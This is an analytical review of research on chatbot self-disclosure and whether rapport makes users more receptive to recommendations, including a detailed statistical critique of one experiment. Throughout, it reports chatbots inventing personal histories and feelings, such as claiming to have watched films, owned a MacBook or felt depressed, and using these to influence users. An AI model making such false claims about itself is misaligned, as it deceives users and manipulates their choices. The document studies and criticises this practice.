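# Chatbot self-disclosure and persuasion: the evidence on recommendations and the risks of rapport-based influence

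## What self-disclosure, rapport and persuasion mean for a chatbot

Self-disclosure means telling someone something personal about oneself. Psychologists regard it as one of the main ways strangers become friends. Chatbots, the programs that hold conversations in text or speech, can do something similar. A chatbot that recommends films may mention one it "loved", and a chatbot that gives advice on stress may add that it had a hard week too. Designers want to know whether such remarks work, because a user who feels close to a chatbot may also take its advice. The answer also matters to users because the chatbot never had the experiences it describes.

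Rapport is a feeling of connection, mutual attention and ease with a conversation partner. Persuasion is any attempt to change what someone believes or does, and much of it works by giving reasons. Rapport-based influence is a narrower idea. It is a change in someone's beliefs or choices that comes from rapport rather than from the reasons given. Suppose a chatbot recommends a heist film to a user who likes heist films, and the user agrees to watch it. If the user would have ignored the same recommendation from a colder chatbot, rapport was part of the reason they agreed.

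### Three depths of disclosure

Communication researchers sort disclosures by depth. In *Dialoging Resonance*, Liang, Shi and colleagues (2021) applied this scheme to a chatbot that made small talk with 372 people before recommending something to them. Factual disclosure gives facts about oneself, as when the chatbot said, "I remember watching Titanic." Cognitive disclosure gives opinions and preferences, as in its remark on online shopping: "I think it's a great idea as it's safer and more convenient." Emotional disclosure gives feelings: "Good movies always makes me relaxed after a long day's work."

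People usually mix facts, opinions and feelings when they disclose something about themselves. Someone who says they find horror films disgusting and are too scared to watch them has disclosed both an opinion and a feeling, so Liang and colleagues let their emotional chatbot use facts and opinions as well. The boundaries between these categories are also partly a matter of convention. When the same researchers classified users' replies, they counted a bare "yes" to a question about opinions as factual, and they counted a reply as emotional if it had an exclamation mark or an emoji. "Emotional disclosure" in this literature can therefore include replies that reveal little about a person's feelings.

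### Why a machine's disclosure might work at all

The idea that depth matters comes from social penetration theory, which the psychologists Irwin Altman and Dalmas Taylor published in 1973. They compared a person to an onion, with details such as occupation and taste in music in the outer layers, and fears and painful memories in the inner ones. A relationship deepens as two people work inward, usually covering more topics before they go deep on any. At each step they weigh how opening up might help or harm them, and they can also pull back.

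Reciprocity, the tendency to answer a disclosure with one of one's own, sustains mutual disclosure. Ferland, Qu and Koutstaal (2026), in *Personally speaking*, define it strictly, requiring the reply to be about as intimate as the disclosure that prompted it. Reciprocity suggests that if a chatbot is designed to open up, the user should open up too and feel closer to it. Cox (2025), in *Theory of Mind and Self-Disclosure to CUIs*, traces a line of chatbot experiments to this reasoning.

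The reasoning also assumes that people respond to a machine's disclosure roughly as they would to a person's. The "computers are social actors" account, which Clifford Nass, Byron Reeves and others developed in the 1990s, supports this assumption. According to this account, people apply social habits to any machine that shows social cues, and language is one of the strongest cues. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) summarises the original experiments, in which people returned a computer's politeness, applied gender expectations to a computer with gender cues, and favoured a computer on their own team. They did so even while denying that a computer deserved social treatment, which suggests that they acted more from habit than from belief.

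Those computers followed fixed rules and kept no record of the user, and most of the experiments involved a single session. *The Artificial Personality Model* (2026) still treats the core assumption as valid, with possible exceptions such as desktop PCs. A stricter test gives people either a human or a machine partner, keeps the partner's behaviour and performance the same, and compares the responses. Zhou, Corbett and colleagues (2026) pooled 146 such studies in *A systematic review and meta-analysis of psychological and behavioural responses*.

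Reading their results takes one piece of statistics. The effect size d is the difference between two group averages divided by the spread (the standard deviation) of individual scores:

d = (average of group A − average of group B) / standard deviation

If one group rates a recommendation 3.8 out of 5 on average, another rates it 3.5, and individual ratings have a standard deviation of 0.6, then d is 0.5. Researchers usually call 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Even with a medium effect, the groups overlap heavily. If scores follow a bell curve, about 69% of the higher group scores above the lower group's average, compared with 50% when there is no effect. Meta-analyses often report Hedges' g, which is d corrected for small samples and is interpreted the same way.

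Zhou and colleagues found that people disclosed about as much to machines as to humans (g = 0.03) and relied on them about as readily (−0.02). People rated machines slightly lower on relational qualities such as rapport (−0.16), but the difference was not statistically significant. They found machines clearly less likeable (−0.35) and less competent (−0.46), and behaved clearly less generously towards them (−0.65).

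So the social-actors account is good at predicting how people conduct a conversation but bad at predicting how much they care about the partner. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to persuade through rapport, because people seem to like the machine less from the start. The comparison is limited, however, because the literature search ended in February 2024, too early for most work on current chatbots, and the disclosure figure measures what humans revealed, not how they react when the machine discloses something. Researchers also disagree about the long run. Ferland and colleagues report that some expect regular users to settle for a reduced kind of social partner and stop looking for reciprocity, while others think reciprocal disclosure helps keep users satisfied.

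### The missing life

Social penetration theory assumes that speakers have something to disclose, believe what they disclose, and take a risk by disclosing it. That risk is part of why listeners value the disclosure. A chatbot's "I remember watching Titanic" meets none of these conditions. Chen (2026) concludes in *Pole-Anchored Measurement of Relational Positioning* that a language model has no autobiography, so any first-person past it produces must be fabricated. A good name for this is invented autobiography, meaning personal history, experience or feeling that a chatbot states in the first person but has not lived.

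Such lines may still have an effect. When the chatbot in the experiment by Liang and colleagues said it had spent a week stuck at its house, one participant replied "I didn't know chatbots had a house!" and then described working, reading and letting the dog in and out. This is only one person, but the response fits the social-actors account, because the participant noticed the absurdity and reciprocated anyway. Whether a disclosure influences people is a separate question from whether it is honest.

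Some first-person statements are also accurate factual disclosures, such as when a chatbot identifies itself as a language model. Opinions are harder to classify, since a model may quite consistently favour one film over another without having seen either. Even modest self-descriptions are poor evidence about the model, however. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) ran nine evaluations of how language models describe their own behaviour and found that they mostly described AI assistants in general. Putting the question in the first person made the answers more flattering but no more specific to the model.

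### Where the lines come from

In older systems, people wrote the disclosures. For each topic of small talk, Liang and colleagues prepared a separate line for each depth of disclosure. Their software generated a short response to the user's last message and then attached the scripted line. Scripting lets experimenters control the depth closely and change it while keeping the topics the same.

A language model can produce self-disclosures that nobody scripted. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) offer an account of how this happens, based largely on work with Claude, which is made by their employer, Anthropic. During pre-training, a model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of mostly human writing. Doing this well requires some model of the people and characters in that writing, including how they talk about themselves. Post-training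 then adjusts the system to reliably produce the replies of one character, a helpful Assistant. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) describes the same two stages. On this view, a user is talking to a character that draws on human examples.

That would explain why chatbots sometimes talk as if they were human. Asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 referred to "our ancestors" and "our bodies". A Claude model running a vending business promised a customer that it would make a delivery in person, wearing a navy blazer and red tie. OpenAI's o3 sometimes said it had run code on its own MacBook Pro. *A Taxonomy of Linguistic Expressions That Contribute To Anthropomorphism of Language Technologies* (2025) includes a case in which Meta AI offered an air conditioner that it "never ended up using".

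Deliberate design also plays a part. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a shorter version for general readers, acknowledges that the company trains Claude to respond warmly, but describes human-like behaviour as the default rather than something developers must instil. Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is, and a developer's explanation of its own product deserves some caution. Still, Claude's claim about wearing a blazer is hard to explain as the result of deliberate training.

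Operators can make a chatbot disclose more or less than it would by default. They can do this through the system prompt, a set of instructions placed before the conversation. *LLM Persona Unlearning* (2026) describes how a system prompt can steer a model simply by describing the desired persona. A company can give its chatbot a hometown and a favourite film in two sentences. Chen tried to separate the effect of such instructions from the model's own tendency. In the test conversations, a user shared a real experience and asked for a response in kind. The model invented a past on about 39% of turns, with details such as pets, a working-class childhood and a recent breakup. Under a plain assistant prompt, the rate was still 22%. A single instruction not to claim a past cut the 39% rate to 1%, while an unrelated rule did not.

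Chen chose this material to provoke disclosure, so the 22% figure doesn't estimate the rate in everyday chats. The 1% figure is more useful. If one line of instructions removes nearly all the invented autobiography, a company that leaves it in its product has chosen to keep it, or at least neglected to remove it.

Many chatbots save facts about the user outside the model and retrieve them in later conversations. A chatbot can use these facts to tailor what it discloses about itself. For example, a saved note about a user's sick father could prompt it to tell a matching story. But better recall does not necessarily bring people closer. Cox notes that precise recall of earlier remarks may make users feel more judged, and that people who talked to a chatbot with no memory between sessions described not feeling judged at all.

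### From disclosure to action

The case for self-disclosure as a persuasive tool depends on a chain of effects. The chatbot discloses something, and the user feels closer to it and trusts it more. The user then judges its recommendation more useful (attitude), plans to follow it (intention) and follows it (behaviour). These last three steps are easy to confuse. Liang and colleagues measured attitude by asking participants whether following a film recommendation would be useful, wise and beneficial, and intention by asking whether they planned to follow it. They did not check whether anyone watched the film.

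Answers of this kind are self-reports. They are the natural way to measure closeness, which is a feeling, but they are weak evidence of behaviour. Participants can tick "I plan to" without committing to anything, and they may guess what the researchers hope to see.

If participants are randomly assigned to a chatbot that discloses or one that doesn't, the groups should otherwise differ only by luck, so a reliable difference in their answers must come from the chatbot they met. But random assignment doesn't determine how close participants feel to the chatbot. If the disclosing chatbot scores higher on both closeness and attitude, closeness may have improved the attitude. The disclosure may also have worked as a reason ("I really enjoyed that one" sounds like information about the film), or a livelier conversation may have raised every rating. Showing that closeness itself persuades people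 therefore takes further evidence.

Better social skills can also improve users' opinions of a chatbot without clearly changing how much they use it or their health. *Effectiveness of Communication Competence in AI Conversational Agents for Health* (Qin, Nan and colleagues, 2025) pooled 25 experiments with 4,525 participants on health chatbots with better social skills, including self-disclosure, empathy, humour and small talk. These skills improved what users thought of the chatbot (g = 0.45). The estimates for use of the chatbot, which combined intended and actual use, and for health outcomes were 0.11 and 0.18, and neither differed reliably from zero. The health estimate is very imprecise (95% confidence interval −0.13 to 0.50), so a useful benefit and no benefit are both possible.

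Such a pattern should be common, because some of the effect is likely to be lost at each link. Suppose a disclosure raises closeness by half a standard deviation, and each later link passes on half of the change that reaches it. Attitude then rises by 0.25, intention by about 0.13 and behaviour by about 0.06. These numbers are made up, and a disclosure may also affect behaviour by other routes. But effects this small are hard to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.5 at the usual significance level, a researcher needs about 64 people in each of two groups. For an effect of 0.06, each group needs over 4,000. An experiment with a few hundred participants can therefore measure an effect on closeness reasonably well but is unlikely to detect such a small effect on behaviour. If it finds no change in behaviour, the effect may be absent or just too small to detect.

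## The direct test: emotional disclosure before a recommendation

The experiment by Liang and colleagues comes closest to a direct test of whether a chatbot's disclosures make users more receptive to its recommendations. They asked users what they thought of both the chatbot and the thing it recommended. Earlier researchers had asked only what users thought of the disclosing chatbot and, sometimes, whether they would use it again.

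The experiment has appeared in three versions, all with 372 participants and the same four groups. Liang, Shi and colleagues posted the first, *Discovering Chatbot's Self-Disclosure's Impact on User Trust, Affinity, and Recommendation Effectiveness*, in June 2021. Liang and colleagues posted a revision, *Dialoging Resonance*, in November 2022. The Proceedings of the ACM on Human-Computer Interaction published the third version, *Dialoging Resonance in Human-Chatbot Conversation*, in April 2024. The numbers below come from the 2022 revision.

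### Four chatbots and two conversations

The researchers recruited self-described movie lovers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each person had two typed sessions with the same chatbot, one about films and one about life during the COVID-19 pandemic, lasting about half an hour in total. The researchers randomly assigned 106 people to a chatbot that disclosed only facts about itself, 91 to a "cognitive" chatbot that also disclosed opinions, and 85 to an "emotional" chatbot that disclosed facts, opinions and feelings.

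The remaining 90 people chatted with an adaptive chatbot. It began by sharing facts, used a text classifier to label the depth of each user message, and moved up to the deepest level the user had reached so far. Since the classifier treated exclamation marks and words like "wow" as signs of emotion, one lively reply could be enough to make the chatbot start expressing feelings.

Small talk covered six or seven subjects per session, such as favourite actors, or shopping and diet in lockdown. The chatbot then made a recommendation that the user had not asked for. In the film session it picked a popular film with the user's favourite actor or in their favourite genre, and tried another if they had seen it. In the COVID-19 session every chatbot gave the same advice, to unplug for half an hour and take a walk or do some gardening. The sample conversations show how the wording differed:

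| Point in the conversation | Factual | Cognitive | Emotional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourite actor | Only asks the user | "He consistently gives great performances" | "he made me almost fall in love with Jack" |
| Feeling down in quarantine | Only asks the user | "staying at home might make people feel a bit depressed" | "Sometimes I feel a bit depressed when I see people staying at home" |
| Recommending a film | Gives genre and star | "I really enjoy watching it" | "I just cannot stop thinking about it after I watched it" |
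| Recommending a walk | Only gives the advice | "They can really help people feel better" | "I look forward to seeing if they are helpful for you!" |

This chatbot predates today's language models. The team built it from Amazon's toolkit for conversational bots and parts of Gunrock 2.0, an entry in Amazon's Alexa Prize competition for social chatbots. Blender, a language model with 2.7 billion parameters, wrote most of the short responses that came before the scripted lines, and keyword filters were supposed to keep those responses at the right depth of disclosure. In the factual condition, the filter removed sentences with words such as "agree", "think", "glad" or "sorry". Some opinions still got through. In one sample conversation, the factual chatbot tells a user, "I liked that part too."

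One user was surprised when the chatbot said it was stuck at its house. Blender probably generated that remark too, because the rest of the message follows the script. The team had a filter for lines that clearly contradicted being a chatbot, such as one about eating at home with a wife, but it missed this one. Liang and colleagues took the user's surprise as a sign that people have expectations about what a chatbot can have experienced, and suggested studying which disclosures seem reasonable to users. The groups did not differ in how eerie they rated the chatbot.

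### What the small talk changed

Users disclosed more when the chatbot disclosed more. The researchers ran the classifier over the user messages in the three non-adaptive groups. In film sessions, users gave a higher share of opinions and feelings after the chatbot's cognitive or emotional lines than after its factual ones. In COVID-19 sessions their disclosures deepened at each step, from factual to cognitive and from cognitive to emotional. Replies got longer too:

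| Chatbot's last line | Average reply, films | Average reply, COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | 6.7 words | 9.7 words |
| Cognitive | 8.5 words | 11.5 words |
| Emotional | 8.9 words | 12.4 words |

Word count did not differ significantly between cognitive and emotional lines, but both differed clearly from factual lines. Users' most common level of disclosure was one or two steps below the chatbot's.

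These reciprocity effects are small. The test statistics imply associations between about 0.08 and 0.13, where 0 means no association and 1 a perfect one. The researchers also treated every message as an independent observation (1,855 in one comparison), although each person wrote many. They grouped messages by the line just before them, regardless of which chatbot produced it. People were randomly assigned to a chatbot, but the emotional and factual lines were not randomly assigned to topics, so some of the difference may come from the questions.

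After each session, participants filled in a survey with three questions per scale, each answered from 1 to 5. Six scales covered the conversation and the chatbot: engagement, closeness, warmth, competence, human-likeness and eeriness. Another three covered the recommendation: enjoyment (liking it and finding it interesting), attitude and intention. Answers within each scale agreed closely.

The researchers compared groups with t-tests. The t value is the difference between two averages divided by the uncertainty of that difference, and in samples of this size a value beyond about 2 counts as significant. Combined with the group sizes, it also gives the effect size d. These are the main differences on the conversation scales:

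| Scale | Session | Higher-rated chatbot | t | Implied d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | Films | Cognitive over factual | 1.99 | 0.28 |
| Engagement | Films | Emotional over factual | 2.51 | 0.37 |
| Closeness | Films | Emotional over factual | 2.49 | 0.36 |
| Warmth | Films | Emotional over factual | 2.53 | 0.37 |
| Warmth | COVID-19 | Emotional over cognitive | 2.10 | 0.32 |
| Competence | Films | Cognitive over factual | 2.58 | 0.37 |
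| Competence | Films | Emotional over factual | 2.25 | 0.33 |

In the COVID-19 sessions, the emotional chatbot was also more engaging than the cognitive one. Liang and colleagues suggest that people who had suffered in the pandemic expected some sympathy and found a chatbot's opinions about lockdown hard to relate to because it had never lived through one. The result for closeness, the supposed first step toward persuasion, came only from the film sessions.

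The adaptive chatbot did worse than the emotional one. Users found it less warm than the emotional chatbot in both sessions, and less warm than the cognitive chatbot when they talked about films. Overall it performed about as well as the factual chatbot or slightly better, and it did not improve how people received the recommendation. The researchers say it was too passive, since it opened up only after the user did. But most users replied briefly and factually, so it may simply have behaved like the factual chatbot for much of the conversation. Either way, a designer who wants a chatbot to seem warm in a short chat would do better to have it open up first.

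### The result for recommendations

The emotional chatbot scored higher than the cognitive one on two of the three recommendation scales. Participants enjoyed its recommendations more, t(350) = 2.01, and had a more positive attitude towards following them, t(350) = 2.42. Intention to follow them did not differ significantly between levels of disclosure.

The attitude result corresponds to a d of about 0.26, and the enjoyment result to about 0.21. If the scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.26 means about 60% of the emotional group had a better attitude than the average person in the cognitive group.

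Attitudes do not seem to have risen steadily with the depth of disclosure. If the emotional chatbot had led the factual one by 0.26, as it led the cognitive one, t would have been about 2.5 because the factual group was larger. Liang and colleagues report no such result, so the factual chatbot's recommendations probably did somewhat better than the cognitive chatbot's. This does not fit well with the idea that warmth carries over to the recommendation, because users in the film sessions had found the cognitive chatbot warmer and more engaging than the factual one. But the researchers pooled both sessions for the recommendation scales, so the pattern for films alone may have been different.

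Also, every chatbot in the experiment disclosed something about itself. Even the factual one claimed to remember watching the user's favourite film. The results therefore compare kinds of disclosure but don't show whether any of them works better than none.

### From agreeing to accepting

The abstract's wording became stronger with each version. In 2021, Liang and colleagues wrote that participants "enjoyed and agreed more with the recommendations", which fairly describes the result. By 2022 this had become "a higher tendency to accept the recommendation", and the abstract of *Dialoging Resonance in Human-Chatbot Conversation* has "a higher likelihood of accepting the recommendation".

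No scale in the 2022 revision measured acceptance itself. The closest was intention, since someone who accepts a film recommendation presumably plans to watch the film, and the researchers found no significant difference in intention. The word "accept" may have started as a loose synonym, since they already used it in the text of the 2021 version for a higher score on the agreement scale, which they later renamed attitude. But anyone who reads only the abstract will think that more people accepted the recommendation.

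*Designing Mental Health Chatbots* (Shan, 2025), a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, repeats that misreading. It cites the experiment as showing that self-disclosing chatbots can increase users' willingness to follow recommendations.

The researchers' explanation for the null result changed as well. In 2021 they suggested that the recommendations may not have suited people's circumstances, for example if someone had no time for a film or the weather was bad for a walk. In 2022 they suggested that people were less inclined to follow advice they had not asked for. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiment did not test either of them.

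The data are also compatible with disclosure affecting intentions as much as attitudes, or with it having no effect on intentions. With groups of this size, the emotional chatbot could have led the cognitive one by as much as 0.2 on intention without the difference reaching significance, and its lead on attitude was only 0.26. Liang and colleagues mention a non-significant trend towards stronger intentions at deeper levels of disclosure.

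In the sample film conversations, the chatbot ends by asking whether the user would consider watching the film. The answers could have served as another measure, but the researchers do not report how many people in each group said yes. The answers might not have been very informative anyway. All three sample users agree, including one whose chatbot recommended *Captain Phillips* and then described the plot of *Turner & Hooch*, in which a detective adopts a dog to help find a killer.

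### Two ratings from each person

The statistics reported for enjoyment and attitude don't match the group sizes. The number in brackets after t is the degrees of freedom, which in an ordinary comparison of two groups is the number of observations minus two. The cognitive and emotional groups had 91 and 85 people, 176 in total, so the degrees of freedom should be 174, but the reported figure is 350.

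The difference disappears if each person counts twice, once per session, because 176 × 2 − 2 = 350. The human-likeness result, for which the researchers also combined the sessions, fits the same pattern: it compares 85 people with 106 and has 380 degrees of freedom, which is 191 × 2 − 2. So the researchers seem to have treated each person's two ratings as if they came from two different people.

A person's two ratings are likely to be related, since some people give high marks to everything and others rarely do. The second rating then adds less information than a rating from a new person would. If the correlation between the two ratings is ρ, the corrected value is approximately:

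corrected t = reported t / √(1 + ρ)

The value of t stays the same if the two ratings are uncorrelated, and shrinks by about 30% if they are perfectly correlated, since the second rating is then a copy of the first. The table shows the resulting p-values, using 174 degrees of freedom. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the two chatbots were equally good, and researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05.

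| Correlation between a person's two ratings | Attitude: t | Attitude: p | Enjoyment: t | Enjoyment: p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.42 | 0.017 | 2.01 | 0.046 |
| 0.3 | 2.12 | 0.035 | 1.76 | 0.080 |
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 0.050 | 1.64 | 0.10 |
| 0.7 | 1.86 | 0.065 | 1.54 | 0.12 |

The attitude result stays significant only if the correlation is below about 0.5. The enjoyment result stays significant only if the correlation is below about 0.04, so almost any positive correlation would make it nonsignificant. These limits would be slightly higher if people generally rated films higher than walks, or the reverse, because everyone rated both.

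Liang and colleagues do not report the correlation between each person's two ratings. A correlation of 0.5 would not be surprising, because each person rated the same chatbot twice within half an hour on identical questions. But a film and a walk have little in common, and someone can easily like one suggestion and not the other. The attitude result could therefore be statistically significant or not. Anyone with the data could settle this in minutes by averaging each person's two ratings before comparing the groups. This calculation applies to the analysis in the 2022 revision and not necessarily to the one in the journal.

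The number of comparisons weakens the result further. Four groups make six pairs, and three recommendation scales make 18 possible tests. If disclosure had no effect, 18 tests at the usual 0.05 threshold would still produce about one significant result on average. The simplest correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which lowers it to about 0.003. The attitude result is far from meeting that threshold, even with no correlation between sessions. This correction is strict for outcomes that overlap as much as these do, but the researchers report no correction at all. They also highlight a result other than the comparison between the shallowest and deepest disclosure, which the theory would suggest testing first.

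The researchers tested engagement, closeness and warmth separately for each session, which avoids the double counting. But these results come from an even larger set of 72 possible tests (six scales, six pairs and two sessions). Several of them point in the same direction for the emotional chatbot, so chance alone is a less likely explanation for them than for the recommendation result, which is based on two overlapping scales from one comparison.

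The effect may still be real, and a d of 0.26 may be about right, but the experiment was too small to establish that. An experiment with one rating per person needs about 230 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size. Smaller experiments that find a significant effect also tend to overestimate its size, because an effect this small reaches significance in them only when chance pushes the estimate up.

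### What else differed between the chatbots

Even if the attitude effect is real, something other than self-disclosure could have caused it. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that message length is one possible cause, since the chatbots with deeper disclosures wrote longer messages. Longer messages can make a chatbot seem more attentive or fluent, whatever they are about.

The recommendations also differed. In the sample conversations, the emotional chatbot calls the film one of its favourites, while the factual chatbot only names the genre and the star. A personal endorsement is a social explanation, which gives the user a reason to watch the film. In the COVID-19 sessions, the emotional chatbot said it looked forward to finding out whether the advice helped, which sounds like concern for the user. Isolating the effect of the small talk would have required every chatbot to word its recommendations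 the same way.

The test also doesn't separate disclosure from empathy. The researchers designed the emotional chatbot to share feelings or express empathy, and several of the comments they quote praise the empathy. "I feel really sorry to see people forced to stay home" reveals a supposed feeling, but it is also a kind response. The filter on the factual chatbot removed generated sentences containing "sorry" or "glad", so some of the apparent benefit of emotional disclosure may come from ordinary politeness.

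In the 2022 abstract, Liang and colleagues write that emotional disclosure strengthened the relationship and "thus" made the recommendation more effective. In the discussion, they more accurately call this causal explanation speculation. They report no test of whether the people who felt closer also liked the recommendation more. In the film sessions, users also rated the more disclosing chatbots as more competent, so they may have trusted the recommendation for that reason.

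A smaller concern comes from the ethics statement, in which the researchers say they fully informed participants about the study's purpose and the chatbot's intent, and monitored conversations for harm. Informing participants was right, but it also made it easier for them to guess which answers the researchers hoped for. The researchers do not discuss in the statement whether a chatbot should claim to have watched films or felt depressed.

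### Follow-ups with newer chatbots

No published replication with a current language model seems to exist. Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 test something similar, but none varies a chatbot's self-disclosure and then measures how people respond to its recommendation.

Oh, Jung and colleagues (2026) came closest to this test in *Dynamic In-Group Persona Generation for Enhancing Human-AI Rapport*. They recruited 210 people to discuss their own career worries with a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, and analysed data from 170 of them. For one group, the chatbot disclosed nothing. For another, it made brief, general disclosures, such as saying it admired cardiology because of "the heart's intricate systems". For the third, it played a character with a history like the user's own, and could describe, for example, winning a promotion after going unnoticed at work.

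General disclosure did very little. On a seven-point scale, people rated their bond with the chatbot an average of 2.9 without disclosure, 3.3 with general disclosure and 4.3 with the matching character. Their average ratings of how relevant the chatbot felt to them were 4.2, 4.2 and 5.8. With general disclosure, users were no more likely to reveal something personal after a deep disclosure by the chatbot than after its other messages (43% against 45%). With the matching character, they were more likely to do so after a deep disclosure (62% against 25%).

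This suggests that a disclosure's effect depends on whether it connects with the user's own situation. But the general disclosures were shallow, averaging only 0.8 on a depth scale from 0 to 3, so this was not a fair test of emotional disclosure. People in the third group had also picked their character from five options, and Oh and colleagues acknowledge that choosing may itself have raised the ratings. The researchers did not ask participants what they thought of the career advice.

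Shan compared factual and emotional disclosure using a scripted chatbot and 94 people who role-played a stressed student. The factual version got the highest average ratings for trust, comfort and willingness to disclose, but those differences were not significant. Willingness to disclose showed a significantly more negative change after the emotional version, which claimed that it had also felt overwhelmed during exams. This evidence is weak because participants only rated how much they would be willing to share, without sharing anything, and the thesis contradicts itself on whether each person used one chatbot or all three.

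In the one test outside the laboratory, *AI with Friends?*, Jeong and Jung (2025) randomly varied messages to several thousand users of a commercial South Korean platform where people chat with AI characters. Some messages mentioned the character's "acquaintance", "friend" or "close friend". According to their preliminary results, such mentions increased engagement, mainly because users who replied then chatted more intensively. Mentioning a closer friend did not consistently have a larger effect. Jeong and Jung measured behaviour rather than stated intentions, which is rare in this literature, but the behaviour was chatting, not following a recommendation.

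One experiment gives a reason to doubt that a friendlier manner makes a current model more persuasive. In *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026), 407 people decided whether a fictional city should set aside the money that experts recommended for the risks of a flood barrier. They then talked to an assistant running on GPT-5.4, which argued against the experts, and decided again. Some participants talked to a warm assistant that used greetings, praise and emojis, and others to a neutral one. For some participants, the assistant also explained things in terms of their job or hobbies.

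The neutral assistant without this tailoring moved people's confidence the most. Warmth alone and tailoring alone each made the assistant less persuasive, and the two together did no better than the plain version. In every group, most of the people who had first approved the budget rejected it after the conversation, and neither warmth nor tailoring detectably changed how many did. The result does not contradict Liang and colleagues, because emojis are not disclosures and this assistant never claimed a past or a feeling of its own. But it shows that a current model can change most people's decisions without small talk, which leaves less room for rapport to add anything.

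## Personal opinions and experiences given as reasons for a recommendation

Some of the chatbots in the experiment by Liang and colleagues gave social explanations, using their own supposed opinions or experiences as reasons to watch a film. Users may treat such remarks as evidence about the film, whether or not they feel close to the chatbot.

### How people do it

People often explain their taste in films through personal opinions and experiences. Pecune, Murali and colleagues (2019), in *A Model of Social Explanations for a Conversational Movie Recommendation System*, analysed 32 telephone conversations about films from Switchboard, a large collection of recorded calls between American English speakers. Personal opinions made up 39% of the explanations and personal experiences 17%. Most of the rest were facts, such as the plot or the cast, and callers rarely cited anyone else's opinion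 (7%). Anecdotes and remarks about how someone had watched a film almost always came with an opinion. Because callers were asked to discuss films they had seen recently, these figures show how people talk about films, not what persuades anyone to watch one.

People also give personal opinions and experiences when they recommend things other than films. In *A Diary Study of Social Explanations for Recommendations in Daily Life* (Zhang, Jin and Chen, 2022), five recommender-systems researchers spent two months recording recommendations that made a good or bad impression on them. The items ranged from restaurants to shampoo. Of the 110 entries with a social explanation, 80% contained a personal opinion and 40% a personal experience. One participant was curious about a film that a friend had called the best she had seen that year, but hesitated because the friend did not share her interests.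 The participant said that if she disliked the film, she would probably ignore this friend's film recommendations in future.

Hayati, Kang and colleagues (2020), in *INSPIRED*, examined whether giving personal reasons is associated with successful recommendations. They collected 1,001 typed conversations in which one crowd worker recommended a film to another, who could then accept or reject it and watch as much of the trailer as they liked. All but 12 accepted. Yet 123 of those who accepted did not finish the trailer and said they weren't interested, and another 289 gave other reasons for not finishing it. Accepting a recommendation commits people to very little, so acceptance in a conversation is a poor predictor of what they do next.

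The researchers therefore counted a recommendation as successful only if the person watched more than half of the trailer and rated it 4 or 5 out of 5. They compared 532 successes with 135 clear failures using logistic regression. In this model, each additional remark of a given kind multiplies the estimated odds of success by e^b, where b is the coefficient for that kind of remark.

| Kind of remark | Example | Coefficient | Odds multiplied by |
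|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity | "Oh, I love Disney as well." | 0.23 | 1.26 |
| Encouragement | "You should definitely watch it!" | 0.20 | 1.22 |
| Personal opinion | "I really like Disney's more recent princesses" | 0.12 | 1.13 |
| Facts about the film | Plot, actors or awards | 0.09 | 1.09 |
| Personal experience | "I have Disney+ and watched it everyday!" | 0.05 (not significant) | 1.05 |

About 80% of the conversations in this comparison succeeded, and one more opinion corresponds to an increase from that rate to about 82%. Personal experiences had no significant association with success, although Zhang and colleagues cite the work as showing one. Experiences were much rarer than opinions (564 remarks compared with 2,599), so the difference between the two coefficients may be due to chance.

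These are correlations, and the recommenders chose what to say after reading tips on sociable ways to recommend. Someone who can honestly say "I love Disney as well" shares the other person's taste, and so is more likely to pick a film that person will like. Such remarks may therefore have accompanied good recommendations without making them more persuasive. The coefficient for opinions stayed at 0.12 when Hayati and colleagues controlled for the film's genre, popularity and release date, but none of these measures how well the film suited the person.

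They also trained two chatbots on the conversations, one with labels for the recommender's strategies and one without. The 28 people who tried both tended to find the version trained with labels more persuasive and engaging. But that version favoured replies that were long or contained encouragement, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of personal opinions.

### When an opinion is evidence

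A friend's opinion is useful if the friend tends to praise the films you would like and not the others. Suppose you like half the films you see, and your friend praises 90% of the films you would like and 30% of those you wouldn't. By Bayes' rule, the probability that you will like a film your friend praises is:

(0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.75

Suppose a chatbot says it enjoyed every film it recommends. Both percentages become 100%, and the probability goes back to 0.5. The numbers are made up, but any praise that comes with every recommendation contains no information about the film. The chatbot may still have picked a suitable film, but its claim to have enjoyed it gives the user no further reason to watch it.

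A friend also has something to lose by praising a bad film, as the diary entry illustrates. A chatbot can lose a user's trust too, but nothing in its own experience stops it from giving the next film the same praise.

### An agent that chose its opinions by lottery

Pecune and colleagues used the telephone conversations to build SARA, an animated character that recommends films by voice. SARA asked users about the last film they had watched and their favourite genre, director and actor, and then suggested a film. To give a social explanation, the software picked a type at random using the probabilities found in the telephone calls, such as 20% for a positive opinion and 5% for a comparison with another film. It then filled in a sentence of that type and sometimes added a second.

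In a sample conversation, SARA suggests *Goats* and adds "I really enjoyed that one". It recommends *Barbershop: The Next Cut* with "My friends and I saw it in theaters" and says the film had a thoughtful message. The explanation for the third film is just "That's a comedy". So the "social" version mixed plain facts with invented opinions and experiences, which made up only about 56% of the explanations it drew first. Because the draw did not depend on the film, SARA's claim to have enjoyed a film was not evidence of its quality.

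In the experiment, 60 participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk imagined choosing a film for an evening with friends. Pecune and colleagues randomly assigned them to six groups of 10. SARA chose films that matched the user's stated preferences for half the groups, and random films for the other half. Within each half, one group got no explanations, one got explanations that referred to a preference (a favourite actor, for example), and one got social explanations. Participants then rated statements about SARA from 1 to 5. The averages below combine the groups that got random and personalised films, so each comes from 20 people.

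| Statement | No explanation | Preference-based | Social | Significant differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I was satisfied with the films | 2.85 | 2.70 | 3.85 | Social above both |
| The films matched my interests | 2.90 | 2.55 | 3.35 | Social above preference-based |
| SARA gave enough details | 2.80 | 2.80 | 3.95 | Social above both |
| SARA explained her reasoning | 2.35 | 3.60 | 3.15 | Preference-based above none |
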